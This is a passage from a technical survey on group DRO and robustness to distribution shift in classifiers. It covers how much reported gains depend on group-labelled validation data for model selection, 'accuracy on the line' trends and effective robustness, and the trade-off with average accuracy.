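This may be because the ambiguity set contains only mixtures of past periods, while a trend can make future data unlike any of those mixtures. For example, the phrase "neural network attack" gradually moved from computer security to machine learning. Suppose that 10% of preprints with this phrase belonged to machine learning in the first training period, 30% in the second and 45% in the third. Every mixture of the three periods has a share between 10% and 45%, so a future period with a share of 80% lies outside the set.

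Suppose also that a model has only this phrase to go on and that the periods are equally large. ERM then predicts machine learning with the average probability, 28%. Group DRO predicts it with a probability of 45%, which minimizes the cross-entropy loss in the worst period. In the future, group DRO has a lower loss than ERM, 0.76 compared with 1.08, but both models choose computer security and are wrong 80% of the time.

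Group DRO's advantage in loss depends on the direction of the trend. If the same three shares occur in the opposite order, falling from 45% to 10%, group DRO still predicts 45%, because its objective ignores the order of the periods. That prediction now fits the oldest data best, and if the share then falls to 2%, group DRO's loss is 0.60, compared with 0.35 for ERM. Treating past periods as groups makes more sense when conditions recur, as with the seasons, because a future period may then be a mixture of earlier ones.

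## How much of the gain depends on group-labelled validation data?

A training project produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings and each point where training could stop. Their worst-group accuracies can differ by tens of percentage points. In most of the experiments on known groups, researchers used group-labelled validation data to choose among these models, so part of the reported gain may come from that selection.

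### Why average accuracy picks the wrong model

Idrissi and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy throughout training. With group DRO and with reweighting, it peaked early and then fell, while with group subsampling it stayed steadier. Someone who can see worst-group accuracy on validation data can stop at the peak, but average accuracy may give no sign that the peak has passed. Here are two hypothetical stopping points for a CelebA model:

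| Stopping point | Blond men (0.85% of the data) | Everyone else | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 88% | 93% | 93.0% |
| Late | 40% | 96% | 95.5% |

The late model has higher average accuracy, although it misclassifies most blond men. The same problem affects the choice of settings. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training.

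Idrissi and colleagues repeated their selection using average validation accuracy to measure how much performance fell. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four standard datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 points |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 points |
| Reweighting classes | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
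| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 points |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 points |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 points |

Every method lost more than 7 points, the gap between group DRO and ERM in the first column. ERM with group labels for validation only (73.5%) beat group DRO with group labels for training only (65.6%), even though validation sets are much smaller than training sets (about an eighth the size in CelebA).

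But group DRO still leads ERM by 7.0 points under one selection rule and 7.7 under the other, so validation labels raise both methods by about the same amount. The second rule is also a little artificial for group DRO, because anyone with group labels for all the training data could set some of that data aside for validation.

### Methods that need no group labels in training

The problem is more serious for methods whose main attraction is not needing group labels. *Just Train Twice* compared three of them under both selection rules. Learning from Failure trains two networks at once, and examples that the first gets wrong count more in training the second.

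| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds: tuned for average | Tuned for worst group | CelebA: tuned for average | Tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

ERM tuned for the worst group reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, beating all three methods when those were tuned for average accuracy. That comparison unfairly favours ERM, but in Idrissi and colleagues' results, Just Train Twice also fell 3.5 points behind ERM when both were tuned for average accuracy. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) similarly found that, without group-labelled validation data, many methods that infer groups did worse than ERM on CelebA.

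*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing models by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group information. Oracle selection uses information the trainer wouldn't have.

### Class labels recover much of the loss

Class labels, which every classification dataset has, can replace much of what group labels provide. Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training by comparing worst-group test accuracy at the chosen point with the best that an oracle could have picked. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy (accuracy on the class where the model does worst) fell short by 1.8 points on average, compared with 15.0 points for stopping at the highest overall accuracy.

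Those averages cover six datasets that Yang and colleagues selected as representative. On all 12 datasets, the shortfalls are 2.4 and 10.2 points. On Idrissi and colleagues' four datasets, they are 2.7 and 10.8 points, so class labels alone avoid about three quarters of the loss there. This suggests the 15-point losses in the earlier table overstate what group labels add, though Yang and colleagues varied only the stopping point here, while Idrissi and colleagues also chose the settings.

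The benefit depends largely on how unequal the classes are:

| Dataset | Share of rarest class | Shortfall: worst-class accuracy | Shortfall: overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 2% | 6.9 points | 8.2 points |
| CheXpert | 10% | 0.4 points | 30.9 points |
| MIMICNotes | 10% | 0.1 points | 19.9 points |
| CelebA | 15% | 5.0 points | 18.6 points |
| CivilComments | 18% | 3.2 points | 13.7 points |
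| Waterbirds | 23% | 0.8 points | 7.2 points |
| MultiNLI (three classes) | 33% | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| MetaShift | 44% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |

On CelebA, the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rare class. Blond men make up 0.85% of all photographs but 5.7% of the blond ones, so they affect worst-class accuracy more than overall accuracy. ERM is also less accurate on blond women (89.1% in *Just Train Twice*) than on people who aren't blond (95% to 99%). A model that predicts "blond" more often will tend to do better on both blond groups, so worst-class and worst-group accuracy tend to rise together.

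Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy should fail when the classes are balanced and the attributes are not. Suppose two classes are equally common, and 5% of each class has an attribute that misleads the model. An early model gets 90% of the ordinary examples and 80% of the misleading ones right, and a later model gets 95% and 40%. Accuracy on each class is 89.5% for the early model and 92.3% for the later one, so we would select the later model even though it does much worse on the misleading examples.

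MultiNLI has this structure, since only 2.2% of its entailments contain a negation word. But performance dropped little there under either rule, so Yang and colleagues' results hardly test the prediction. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues provide a better test in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023). They tuned ERM on seven datasets, once with human group labels and once with class labels. With class labels, ERM lost nothing on Waterbirds and 0.8 points on CelebA, but 4.1 points on MultiNLI and 5.6 on MetaShift, as expected. It also lost 6.8 points on CivilComments, where the classes are unequal, so class balance can't be the only factor.

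### Choosing a model for a new domain

For domain shift, even complete group labels for the training data don't settle the matter, because the new domain has no validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules in DomainBed. Each involves a different assumption:

- Validation on the training domains chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from those domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
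- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one training domain, tests on it, and repeats this for each training domain. It assumes that the training domains and the new one come from the same wider population of domains.
- Validation on the test domain is an oracle. To limit it, they allowed only one look at the test domain for each combination of settings, at the end of training.

| Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | Group DRO's rank among 14 |
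|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 13th |
| Leave one domain out | 63.2% | 62.7% | 65.0% | tied for 8th |
| Test domain | 68.7% | 67.9% | 69.2% | 11th |

Changing the rule moves ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, but under any one rule the averages of ERM and group DRO differ by at most 1.8 points. CORAL ranks first under all three rules, but the order of the methods below it changes. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, group DRO is 2.9 points behind ERM under the first rule, 3.5 ahead under the second and 0.6 behind under the third.

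The second rule has a drawback for group DRO in particular. Colored MNIST has three domains, so setting aside one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. With one group, group DRO is the same as ERM, so the validation scores are no help in setting its group weights.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for generalizing to new domains is incomplete without a rule for model selection. They also ask researchers to label oracle results clearly. Otherwise someone could compare group DRO's oracle score (67.9%) with ERM's ordinary score (66.6%) and report a gain, although group DRO shows none when both methods use the same selection rule.

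### Inferring the groups

An algorithm can guess the groups if nobody has labelled them. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by visual features, assigns validation images to the same clusters, and tunes on the clusters as if they were real groups.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a deliberately simple model instead. They pretrain a network without labels and fit a linear classifier on its features. They expect this classifier to rely on the spurious attribute, so its predictions can stand in for the missing attribute labels. For example, a landbird that it classifies as a waterbird is probably pictured against water. They then choose the final model by its average accuracy over the groups formed by these predictions and the true labels. Their reported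 results match or beat those of leading methods that tune on real group labels.

Pezeshki and colleagues infer the groups from the mistakes of two networks. Their method, XRM, works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random and train one network on each half.
2. When a network confidently disagrees with the label of an example from the other half, replace that label with the network's prediction some of the time. With two classes and 90% confidence, this happens with a probability of 80%. The changed labels push both networks toward the easy, probably spurious feature.
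3. Choose the settings that lead to the most changed labels.
4. Mark every training or validation example whose original label at least one network gets wrong. The mark and the class together define the group.

Group DRO averaged 80.4% on the four standard datasets when trained and tuned with the inferred groups, compared with 80.5% with human labels and 67.7% with class labels. The inferred groups were less reliable for choosing among ERM models. On CivilComments, selecting a model with them gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.7%, below the 67.2% from class labels and the 74.0% from human labels.

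Pezeshki and colleagues also show why no such method can always work. They built two versions of Colored MNIST with the same pooled training data, in which a digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its color matches 85% of the time. Color is misleading at test time in the first version, and shape is misleading in the second. Group DRO with XRM's groups scored 71% on the first and 57% on the second, while ERM scored 37% and 85%. XRM helps when the feature that networks learn fastest is the misleading one, but no one can tell from the training data alone whether it is.

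### What ProME still assumes

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) learns its features without group labels but makes heavy use of group-labelled validation data. It splits the training examples into two halves according to how strongly the network's features support each example's label, then trains the network to behave similarly on both halves. It uses the validation data to track the best intermediate model, fit a new last layer to each saved version of the network, tune the penalty on that layer, and choose the final model.

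ProME averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The best earlier method with the same access to labels had 83.9%, and group DRO with XRM's inferred groups had 83.1%. (The scores for rival methods come from their own papers, so the conditions differ.)

On Waterbirds, most of the performance seems to come from the labelled validation data. Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the first stage, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After they fitted new last layers, it ranged only from 90.3% to 91.6%, and a version without the penalty that encourages similar behavior did as well as the standard one.

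With the features fixed, fitting the last layer on group-balanced training data gave 73.8% accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 92.5% when it was fitted on validation data. On CelebA, the accuracies were 87.6% and 89.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Waterbirds to its training set having only 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 1,387 photographs in CelebA's smallest group. The network had also trained on those 56 images, so its features for them may differ from its features for new photographs.

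Their selection step can also favor a candidate that overfits the validation set, because they refit each last layer on the full set and then rank the candidates by accuracy on the same set.

### How many labels are enough?

*Just Train Twice* reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 photographs), about the same as with all of it (86.7%). With a twentieth, accuracy dropped to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 photographs) was still enough, with 82.2% compared with 81.1% for the full set. (The caption in the paper places the drop on CelebA, but the table shows it on Waterbirds.)

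The CelebA result is surprising, because 993 photographs would typically include only eight or nine blond men. If a model's true accuracy on blond men is 80%, an estimate from nine photographs has a standard error of 13 points. Such a small sample is probably enough to rule out terrible settings, like those that gave 40.6% above, but it can't show which of two good methods is better.

Other results also suggest caution when validation sets are small. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning across many groups, found that tuning for the worst group worked well with plenty of data but was unreliable in runs with only 260 training examples. When validation data is scarce, it recommends tuning for overall loss, which is often more reliable. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tunes for a mix of worst-group accuracy and overall performance, giving worst-group accuracy more weight when a larger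 fraction of the examples have group labels. All the methods it tested improved as that fraction grew.

The number of validation examples in the smallest group matters more than the total number. If accuracy in that group is 80%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 64 examples. Finding 64 blond men in CelebA would require labelling about 7,500 random photographs, or about 1,100 if hair labels already exist and the annotator looks only at the blond photographs.

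Using validation group labels for fitting as well as tuning probably works better than using them for tuning alone. Among the published scores that Wang and colleagues collected, four methods that used validation groups only for selection averaged 79.5%, while five earlier methods that also used them for fitting averaged 82.6%. The methods differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A small labelled set can serve both purposes through cross-validation, which fits the last layer on most of the examples, tests it on the rest, and repeats with a different portion held out. Group DRO requires far more labels because it needs them for the whole training set, and last-layer retraining did about as well on three of the four standard datasets.

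### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Comparing two methods under different model-selection rules can produce a large gain that has nothing to do with the training method. In Idrissi and colleagues' results, Just Train Twice leads ERM by 16 points when its model is selected by worst-group accuracy and ERM's is selected by average accuracy. When both are selected by worst-group accuracy, the lead is 0.6 points.

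A fair comparison gives every method the same validation examples, the same labels and the same selection rule. Each method should also have the same number of settings and stopping points to choose from, because every extra candidate is another chance to get a lucky score on a small group. If one method can fit its last layer on the validation data, the others should be able to as well.

The comparison should also count every group label a method uses, whether in training or validation. On Waterbirds, group DRO uses 4,795 for training and 1,199 for validation, while last-layer retraining needs only the 1,199. Finally, the validation set should have a mix of groups that a trainer could realistically collect. The balanced validation set for Waterbirds doesn't, because someone who didn't already know about the background problem would have had no reason to build it.

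## Do robust models beat the trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy?

Models that are more accurate on ordinary data usually do better on shifted data too. A comparison on shifted data can therefore mislead if one method produces models with higher ordinary accuracy, even when both methods get the same labels and tuning. To count as robust, a model has to do better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

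### A line through hundreds of models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on photographs from other sources. One source was ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The 78 models with ordinary training all did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but their original accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00). The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet (0.95), which shows objects in unusual scenes, and looser on one set of video frames (0.83).

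The trend is a straight line only after the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages would stop fitting near that limit. Taori and colleagues use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the similar probit, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2.

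Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to large neural networks. CIFAR-10, in the table, is a dataset of small photographs sorted into ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
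| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the regularization, stopping training earlier or using less training data moved models along the line but not off it.

### Effective robustness

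Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}), \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b .$$

They fit $w$ and $b$ to models without any special robustness training. Suppose $w=1$ and $b=-\ln 2$, so that the shift halves the odds of a right answer. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so the line predicts 66.7%. Here are three invented models:

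| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with robust training | 80% | 66.7% | 72.0% | +5.3 points |
| Same network with ERM | 85% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0 |
| Larger network with ERM | 90% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 |

The robust network is the only one above the line, yet it has the lowest accuracy on shifted data. Robust training lowered its ordinary accuracy by 5 points, and its gain over the line's prediction was too small to make up for that loss. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the robust training caused. Here it is 72.0 − 73.9 = −1.9 points. They argue that a useful method should produce models above the line and have positive relative robustness.

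This happened with real models too. On one test of consistency across video frames, networks trained against small adversarial changes to the pixels had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given higher accuracy on the same frames. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one such network did well on both measures, with an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7 points.

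Miller and colleagues point out that a model on the line gains effective robustness if it sometimes replaces its own answer with a random guess. If the larger network above guessed half the time on a task with ten classes, its ordinary accuracy would fall from 90% to 50% and its shifted accuracy from 81.8% to 45.9%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of only 33.3% for a model with 50% ordinary accuracy, so the network would have gained 12.6 points of effective robustness by guessing.

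### Where DRO models fall

The large ImageNet study by Taori and colleagues doesn't show whether DRO beats the trend, because it included no DRO models. They knew of no pretrained ones for ImageNet. Miller and colleagues list DRO among the methods that hadn't improved on ERM, citing earlier work on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and FMoW. The DRO evidence in that work seems to come mainly from FMoW, where group DRO scored 30.8% in the WILDS benchmark and ERM scored 32.3%.

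TableShift allows a rough check of whether DRO models beat the trend. Over the nine tasks that all methods shared, the plain network's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 79.5%, which multiplies its odds of a right answer by 0.77. Applying the same factor to group DRO's unshifted accuracy of 83.2% predicts a shifted accuracy of 79.1%, which is what group DRO scored. The combined entry for chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO scored 0.1 percentage points above its prediction. The few available results on new domains therefore put DRO models on the trend or very close to it.

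Results look very different for shifts between known groups. On CelebA, ERM had 94.9% average accuracy and 47.8% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO had 92.9% and 88.9%. Any rising trend line through the ERM result predicts worst-group accuracy below 47.8% for a model with lower average accuracy, so group DRO's effective robustness is more than 41 points. If the odds of a correct prediction fall by the same factor from average to worst group as they do for ERM, the line predicts 39% for group DRO, and its effective robustness is about 50 points. Its relative robustness, the gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM, is also 41 points, so group DRO meets both of Taori and colleagues' conditions on the shift it was trained for.

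How far group DRO rises above the trend line depends on the baseline. With wider tuning, Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% from ERM on CelebA. Group DRO would be much less far above a line fitted to models like that one. Resampling the groups also produced most of group DRO's gain in the original experiment, so a model can rise above the line without a worst-case objective.

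For subpopulation shift, the choice of score can even reverse the trend. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rises in a line with accuracy on group-balanced data. That is partly built in, since the worst group is a fixed part of the balanced data. But worst-group accuracy was negatively correlated with worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. (A class's precision is the share of predictions of that class that are right.)

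For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 50 of the ill patients and raises 20 false alarms. Another finds 80 and raises 180. The second model's accuracy on ill patients is 80% instead of 50%, but only 31% of its alarms are right, compared with 71% for the first. A model can therefore be above the trend in worst-group accuracy and still be a poor choice where false alarms do serious harm.

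### Why there is a line, and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the trend. Two equally common classes have centers at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. For a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$ and no offset, the probit of the accuracy is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

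Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and add a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ to the center. The new accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is almost zero, leaving a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, an ordinary accuracy of 97.7% corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 91.9%, and 84.1% corresponds to 75.8%, whatever method produced the classifier.

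The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. If an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the models, the trend can disappear. DRO trains against roughly this kind of adversary, so group DRO's 41-point gain on its worst group is consistent with its lack of gain on a new set of photographs. Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift, which would let pretrained models beat the trend.

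On some real shifts, ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably predict shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, which tests models on tumor slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% after the shift. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Effective robustness, which is shifted accuracy minus the accuracy predicted by the trend, therefore means little there.

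The strength of the trend also depends on the kind of noise. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit between ordinary and shifted accuracy was poor ($R^2$ = 0.44). When the noise had the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The simple model predicts this difference, because its linear trend holds when the shift scales the covariance evenly but can fail otherwise.

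*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that higher ordinary accuracy can go with lower shifted accuracy when models memorize wrong labels and the data contain irrelevant "nuisance" features. Training on a larger dataset doesn't fix this and may make it worse.

### Are the benchmarks fit for the question?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, the positive trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the trend, so they consider those datasets unfit for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

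Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. If the test data come from a second hospital where most patients with the condition also have tubes, relying on the tube raises accuracy at both hospitals, and the model looks robust. Only a test with enough untreated patients would reveal that reliance.

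*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes one sufficient condition for a good test: the shift reverses the spurious correlation or makes it a much weaker signal. Colored MNIST reverses it. Color gives the right label 85% of the time in training but only 10% in the new domain, while shape gives the right label 75% of the time in both. A model that uses color for a random fraction $c$ of the digits and shape for the rest has an accuracy of $75+10c$ percent before the shift and $75-65c$ percent after it. Each point of accuracy gained on the training domains by using color therefore lowers accuracy on the new one by 6.5 points.

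If the argument is right, the ties between group DRO and ERM on new domains are weaker evidence about spurious correlations than they seem, because they may come from tests in which using a shortcut didn't lower a model's accuracy. But this isn't evidence for group DRO, which failed on Colored MNIST just as ERM did, even though that test is suitable.

There is also a case for keeping benchmarks that show the linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Many real shifts may leave most shortcuts intact, and someone facing such a shift wants to know which model will be most accurate. Miller and colleagues advise picking the one with the best ordinary accuracy. But it is hard to know in advance which kind of shift will occur.

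### Failures that averages hide

A positive trend over a whole test set can also hide a negative one over much of it. Suppose a model with 80% ordinary accuracy gets 70% right on one part of the shifted data and 60% on the rest, while a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets 65% and 85%. If the first part makes up 60% of the shifted data, their overall accuracies on it are 66% and 73%. The second model is more accurate overall, even though it is less accurate on the part that contains most of the examples.

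Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched seven test sets for subsets on which shifted accuracy fell as ordinary accuracy rose. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, used some of them to find the subsets, and then checked the correlation on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower for six of the test sets.

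| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 (one hospital) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Searching for a negative correlation makes it easier to find one, but two checks suggest that these results aren't due to chance. Random subsets kept the strong positive trend, and the examples that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. The negative correlation weakened but remained when one family of networks was used for the search and another for testing the result.

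It is less clear what the subsets have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions was only slightly more frequent in the chest X-ray subset (68%) than in the full test set (61%), and most of the datasets have no such records. The experiment varied the networks, their pretraining and their settings, but not the training objective. It shows that gains in ordinary accuracy can fail to carry over to many examples, but whether DRO would help with them is an open question. Group DRO would need groups that match these examples, but nobody has labelled any.

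### Compared with larger and more varied pretraining

In Taori and colleagues' study, training on more varied data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts. Most of the gains were small. The best model on ImageNetV2, trained with 300 million extra images, narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the trend line. On ImageNet-R, the largest gain was 29.1 points. Cutting the number of ImageNet training images by up to a factor of 32 lowered accuracy but left models on the same line, so quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

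Pretraining can raise shifted accuracy without lifting a model above the trend line. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet pretraining raised shifted accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW by moving models further up the same line. It also raised shifted accuracy on iWildCam, but there it put models on a different line, perhaps because ImageNet has photos of animals from many more angles than the training cameras capture.

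The most striking gains came from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that the choice of training data explains most of CLIP's robustness, after ruling out training set size, the use of language and the loss function as main causes.

Part of the apparent gain may come from how robustness is measured. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was accuracy on YFCC images. A model tends to score lower on a reference set that doesn't match its training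 data, so the trend line underestimates its accuracy on shifted data.

To solve this, Shi and colleagues predict shifted accuracy from both references at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. CLIP's advantage also shrank. The problem is smaller for DRO because a DRO model and its ERM baseline usually have the same training data.

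Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the gains from more pretraining data and the gains from group DRO. The first column shows the gain from pretraining on 3.6 billion photographs instead of 1.2 million, using ERM in both cases. The second shows the gain from replacing ERM with group DRO and giving it attribute labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Gain from larger pretraining | Gain from group DRO |
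|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +31.5 points | +9.5 points |
| NICO++ | +30 points | +0.2 points |
| CheXpert | +8.3 points | +24.3 points |

The two columns come from different networks with different starting accuracies, so the exact sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But larger pretraining helped most where backgrounds and contexts vary, and group DRO helped most on the chest X-rays, where one label is rare. The earlier results for last-layer retraining on CheXpert show that better pretraining can also be combined with rebalancing.

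The test domains may not be new to a model with web-scale pretraining, a concern that *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also raises. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on their difficult subsets without further training, ordinary and shifted accuracy were again positively correlated, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They don't take this as a sign of robustness, because the ordinary and shifted images may both be new to these models, or both may be familiar.

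### Group DRO on pretrained vision models since 2025

Recent experiments use large pretrained models more often, but they rarely test group DRO itself on them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares its method with group DRO, but it uses ResNet50 and BERT, the same networks as the 2019 experiments. *$A^2$* (2026) uses vision transformers and compares its method with last-layer retraining on the same network. Its method tries to remove the spurious feature from the input before the network can use it.

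*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples containing spurious correlations. One version of the fine-tuning mixed these examples with ordinary ones. This approach changes the training data but keeps the usual objective.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies group DRO to a pretrained image network. The network first learns, without labels, features that should stay the same when the background changes. Fine-tuning then starts with equal fixed weights on all groups. It switches to group DRO's adaptive weights only after several epochs, because group DRO is sensitive early on to the random starting point and to noisy examples from small groups.

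The first phase of this procedure is the same as ordinary training on group-balanced data, a simple method that often matches group DRO. The features should also contain less information about the background by the time the adaptive weights start to change. A high final score could therefore come from the features or the balancing, and measuring group DRO's contribution would require a run that keeps the weights equal throughout.

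## What does worst-case training cost in average accuracy?

Group DRO usually lowers accuracy on the original mix of groups, even when it clearly helps the worst group. The drop can be tiny or larger than the worst group's gain, depending on the model and the data.

### The price of a point

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 points on MultiNLI and 2.8 points on CelebA. The table shows how much average accuracy was lost per point of worst-group accuracy gained, for their tuned models and for the adjustment for small groups.

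| Change of method | Average accuracy lost | Worst-group accuracy gained | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM to group DRO, Waterbirds | 3.5 | 27.7 | 0.13 |
| ERM to group DRO, CelebA | 2.0 | 41.1 | 0.05 |
| ERM to group DRO, MultiNLI | 1.4 | 11.3 | 0.12 |
| Upweighting to group DRO, Waterbirds | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.47 |
| Upweighting to group DRO, CelebA | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Adding the group adjustment, Waterbirds | 2.9 | 5.9 | 0.49 |
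| Adding the group adjustment, CelebA | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 |

On Waterbirds, the last few points of worst-group accuracy came with a much larger drop in average accuracy than the first 21. Group DRO with a strong penalty and no adjustment scored 21 points higher than tuned ERM on the worst group and 0.4 points lower on average. Adding the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 6 more points but lowered average accuracy by about 3. Sagawa and colleagues chose their tuned models by worst-group validation accuracy, so a loss in average accuracy, however large, did not count against a model. Someone who cares about both scores could have chosen the model without the adjustment.

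The same figures show how large a shift has to be before group DRO pays off. On CelebA, its model becomes more accurate overall once blond men make up about 5.5% of the photographs, compared with 0.85% in training. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land have to rise from 1.2% to about 12%. (This assumes that the other groups keep their relative proportions.)

Average accuracy fell more in Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear models, where the shift was a change in class frequencies. For each point of worst-case accuracy gained, their structured method lost 0.30 points of ordinary accuracy on Adult, 1.4 on 20 Newsgroups and 4.5 on MNIST. On Satimage, it lost 7 points without improving worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy here is measured on the worst mix of classes within a limited distance of the training mix, so the gains aren't directly comparable with gains in worst-group accuracy.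 Still, it is probably harder for a linear model to be accurate on every class at once.

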